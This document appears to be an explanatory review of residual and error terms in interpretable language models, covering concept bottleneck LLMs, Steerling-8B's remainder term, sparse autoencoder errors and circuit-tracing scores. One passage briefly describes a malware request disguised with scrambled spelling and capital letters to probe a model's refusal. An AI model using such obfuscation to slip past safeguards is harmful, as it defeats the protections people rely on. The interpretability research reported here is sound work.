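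Similar trade-offs appeared in breast ultrasound, where the concepts were descriptions such as the shape and margin of a lump. One training method minimised the average loss over combinations of corrections, and another minimised the worst loss. When both started from the same uncorrected predictions, worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced useful gain by more. On one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073, so the loss after corrections rose by 0.034. The concept predictions in these models were poor, and a separate test on 146 cases had similar but inconclusive results.

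The increase in loss on the bird task came from the penalty on harmful steps, not from the loss measured after all corrections, so it does not directly count against Res-SCBM. Lai and colleagues also trained bird models on the ordinary prediction loss after partial corrections. This did not reduce harm, but it lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.0046 to 0.0072.

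## What do residual terms do in interpretable language models?

A list of 112 bird concepts may include everything that helps to identify a species, but a list of concepts for general text always leaves something out. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at every position, and many of those choices depend on grammar, spelling or punctuation that no topic label covers. Developers who build a readable concept layer into a text generator therefore add a residual. Researchers who analyse ordinary language models also use a residual to hold whatever their readable description fails to reproduce.

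Both cases start from the hidden state h, a vector that the model computes at each position. It corresponds to the embedding in an image classifier. The output layer has a vector W_y for every token y, and the token's logit is the inner product of h and W_y. If h is a sum of several parts, the logit is the sum of each part's inner product with W_y.

### Unlabelled neurons beside the concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen et al., 2024) presents one kind of model for classifying text and another for generating it. The classifiers have no residual. One of them, with 208 concepts, classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.1% accuracy, against 94.6% for an ordinary network. The concept labels may explain part of this accuracy. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class separately, and a correction step then set a text's label to zero for every concept that belonged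 to a class other than the true one, so the corrected labels reveal the true class. Without this step, accuracy was 90.1%.

The text generators have only a few concepts, such as the four topics of a news dataset, so they also need unlabelled neurons. A final linear layer predicts the next token from the concept neurons and the unlabelled neurons. Unlike PCBM-h, which freezes the concept model first, this design trains all three together, so the final layer can learn to ignore the concepts.

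To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled neurons, and trained those neurons to make the classifier assign equal probability to every concept. They tested the model by setting one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then checking whether the generated text belonged to the chosen class. Perplexity is lower when another language model assigns the text higher probability, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

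| Dataset | Classes | Steering success, with the classifier | Steering success, without it | Perplexity, with | Perplexity, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 116.2 | 59.2 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| AGNews | 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 37.6 | 35.1 |

Without the classifier, steering scores were near chance on SST2 (about 0.5), but on AGNews and DBpedia they were two to three times what an even spread over the classes would give. Sun and colleagues' description of steering without the classifier as close to random therefore fits only SST2. Adding the classifier improved steering greatly on every dataset, with little loss of fluency except on SST2. The accuracy of the concept neurons differed by less than half a percentage point with and without the classifier, so it could not have been used to detect the weak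 steering.

A linear classifier can remove only information that a linear function can extract, so the unlabelled neurons may still encode the concepts nonlinearly, as r = c² − 1 did. In image hybrids, correcting a concept does not change the residual. This problem is smaller in text generation, because once steering has changed a word, that word becomes part of the input to the unlabelled neurons when the model computes the next one, so their values partly reflect the correction.

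### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use a much longer list. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs and has 8 billion parameters. It learns by filling in masked tokens. Before the output layer, it splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts. Each weight is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely it is that the concept is present. The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The remainder is whatever is left:

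ε = h − k̂ − û

Because the remainder comes from subtraction, the three parts always add up to h, and the split by itself changes no prediction. The concepts carry weight only if training makes them do so. Madsen and colleagues train the whole model on the masked tokens and add several pressures:

- A concept loss compares the estimates with labels from an automatic annotator. The labels apply to a passage, not to single tokens, so the model computes the chance that at least one token expresses the concept. With estimates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.
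- A reconstruction loss pulls û toward h minus the contribution of the concepts that are truly present. A perfect match, together with correct concept estimates, would leave ε at zero.
- An independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û.
- Random dropout of ε during training discourages the model from depending on it.

The reconstruction loss trains û to fit a residual, the difference between the hidden state h and the known part. PCBM-h instead trains r on task labels and starts from a network that is already trained, whereas here the network that produces h is still being trained.

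### Removing the remainder

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the model needs the remainder ε by training two smaller versions, each with about 1.5 billion parameters. One kept ε and the other sent only k̂ + û to the output layer. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, the version with ε reached about 0.36 and the version without it stayed near 0.31. Guessing scores 0.25, so removing ε eliminated nearly half of the gain over guessing. The version without ε also had higher prediction loss throughout training.

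Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a stricter design without the residual term ε, in which only the concepts reach the output layer. The concepts' measured share rose to 100% in this version, but only because there was nothing else to count. Madsen and colleagues kept ε because removing it made the model less capable.

A less restricted û might have reduced that loss. To save memory, the model builds every unknown concept's vector from the same 256 basis vectors, so û can vary in at most 256 of the 2,304 dimensions of the smaller models' hidden state. In a separate test, giving each unknown concept its own unrestricted vector raised the concept share from about 0.80 to 0.90 and left accuracy unchanged. The comparison with and without ε used the restricted version, in which ε had more to supply.

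### What the concept share counts

For a token y, Madsen and colleagues define the concept share as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and average it over predictions on held-out text. In Steerling-8B it was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after a shorter run on selected data, and 0.893 after training to follow instructions.

These figures combine named and unknown concepts, so a model would score 0.89 even if named concepts supplied only 5% of the total, unknown concepts 84%, and the remainder 11%. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, û would count as part of the residual, because nobody chose or labelled its contents. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how researchers interpret the unknown concepts after training by finding the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most.

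The absolute values in the formula can also hide cancellation. If the named concepts contribute +5 to a logit, the unknown concepts −5 and the remainder +1, the share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the two concept contributions cancel and the logit equals the remainder's contribution of 1.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* puts the share at over 84% and presents it as a reason to expect that editing concepts will change the model's behavior. The first steering tests only partly supported this expectation. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden states in earlier layers, then had another language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality.

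| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after the second run | 1.25 | 1.06 |

A high concept share didn't guarantee control. After the main run, the share was 0.851, but roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them. The model needed separate training to respond to injected concepts, which the second run provided in short phases.

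The remainder, ε, also determines which edits can work. If a user raises one concept's weight and the software then recomputes ε as h − k̂ − û, the new ε cancels the edit exactly and the prediction stays the same. The edit has an effect only if ε keeps its old value. Adding the vector in earlier layers avoids this problem because it changes h, so all three parts can change.

### Error terms in existing models

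Most language models have no concept layer. To study one, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites hidden vectors as sums of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the feature strengths, σ is a nonlinear function, and ĥ is the attempted reconstruction of h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at or near zero. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it.

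The reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing h with ĥ changes the language model's output. To avoid this, researchers add an error term:

e = h − ĥ

The error term e has no weights and learns nothing from the task. Since ĥ + e = h, adding it to ĥ makes the model compute exactly what it computed before. This would be true even if the features were random or ĥ were zero everywhere, so the restored output is no evidence that the features are good.

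The residuals differ mainly in what determines their values:

| Model | Residual | What determines its value |
|---|---|---|
| PCBM-h | linear layer on the embedding | training on task labels after the concept model is frozen |
| Sun and colleagues | unlabelled neurons | joint training with the concepts |
| Madsen and colleagues | remainder ε | subtraction, with the whole model trained around it |
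| Sparse autoencoder | error term e | subtraction, after the language model is finished |

PCBM-h can perform worse than the original network if r trains badly, as it did on the sound recordings. A model with an error term cannot perform worse than the original, so the important question is how much of the model's behaviour depends on that term.

### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the errors were far from random noise. A linear function of h could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm, or length. Larger autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

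The linear half is the kind of function that r in PCBM-h can express, but it need not consist of missing concepts. If an autoencoder made every feature 10% too weak, ĥ would be 0.9h and e would be 0.1h. A linear function would predict this error perfectly, although the error only repeats features already listed. Engels and colleagues suggest that the other half may be fundamentally different. A slower search for the best feature strengths reduced that half very slightly, and using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more. Their percentages describe the make-up of the error, so they don't show how much of the model's behaviour depends on it.

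Edits can be weakened when the error e contains part of a feature. Suppose the autoencoder reproduces 80% of a feature's true strength. Deleting the feature while keeping e leaves the other 20% in place, much as deleting a concept's weight in PCBM-h leaves the concept's contribution to r. Edits can still be useful. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) deletes features that people judge irrelevant to a classifier's task, and this worked significantly better than deleting neurons, even though the neuron method had an unfair advantage.

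### How much of the behaviour depends on the error

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence directly. A language model's layers contain attention, which moves information between positions, and blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process it. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs and is related to the sparse autoencoder.

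Without error terms, their largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. It had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but small errors in one layer affect every later layer. The test was demanding because it included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two would probably agree more often on easier text.

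With error terms, the outputs match on every prompt by definition. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes this version as preserving the original MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues use it to graph how the prompt's tokens activate features and how those features lead to the answer. Each error term is a node in the graph that influences other nodes but has no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace the computation back past it.

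They score the graphs in two ways. The completeness score is the share of influence on the important nodes that comes from features and tokens, with errors making up the rest. The replacement score counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the answer without starting at an error. These are the scores for one example prompt:

| Replacement | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
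| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Errors supplied about a fifth of the influence at each step in both graphs, but they accounted for 39% of the total influence on the answer in the first and 63% in the second. Path length may explain the difference, because errors can enter at every step. Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer version and 3.7 for the other. If each step keeps 80% of the influence in the first and 78% in the second, the share left at the end is 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the scores in the table. This supports the explanation only roughly, because the example graph for the path lengths comes from a different prompt.

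Error nodes can be much more common on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal.

A replacement model that exactly matches the original model on a prompt can still behave differently when something changes, because its error terms are constants calculated for that prompt. They stay fixed after an edit, whereas the computation they stand for could change. After edits to features, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions in the two models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction). However, the normalised squared error was already about 0.4 at that layer, and the differences grew over later layers.

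### Newer doubts and an alternative

Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones on some standard tests, including tests of editing. Training the same autoencoder from different random starting points also produced different sets of features. Each set has its own error term, and adding that term restores the same output.

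*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead concerns circuits made of the model's own neurons. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant, so this approach needs no autoencoder and has no reconstruction error. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero to make the rest easier to interpret, and found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on their measures. Leaving out neurons also creates a remainder, because the ones that are kept no longer add up to the full output.
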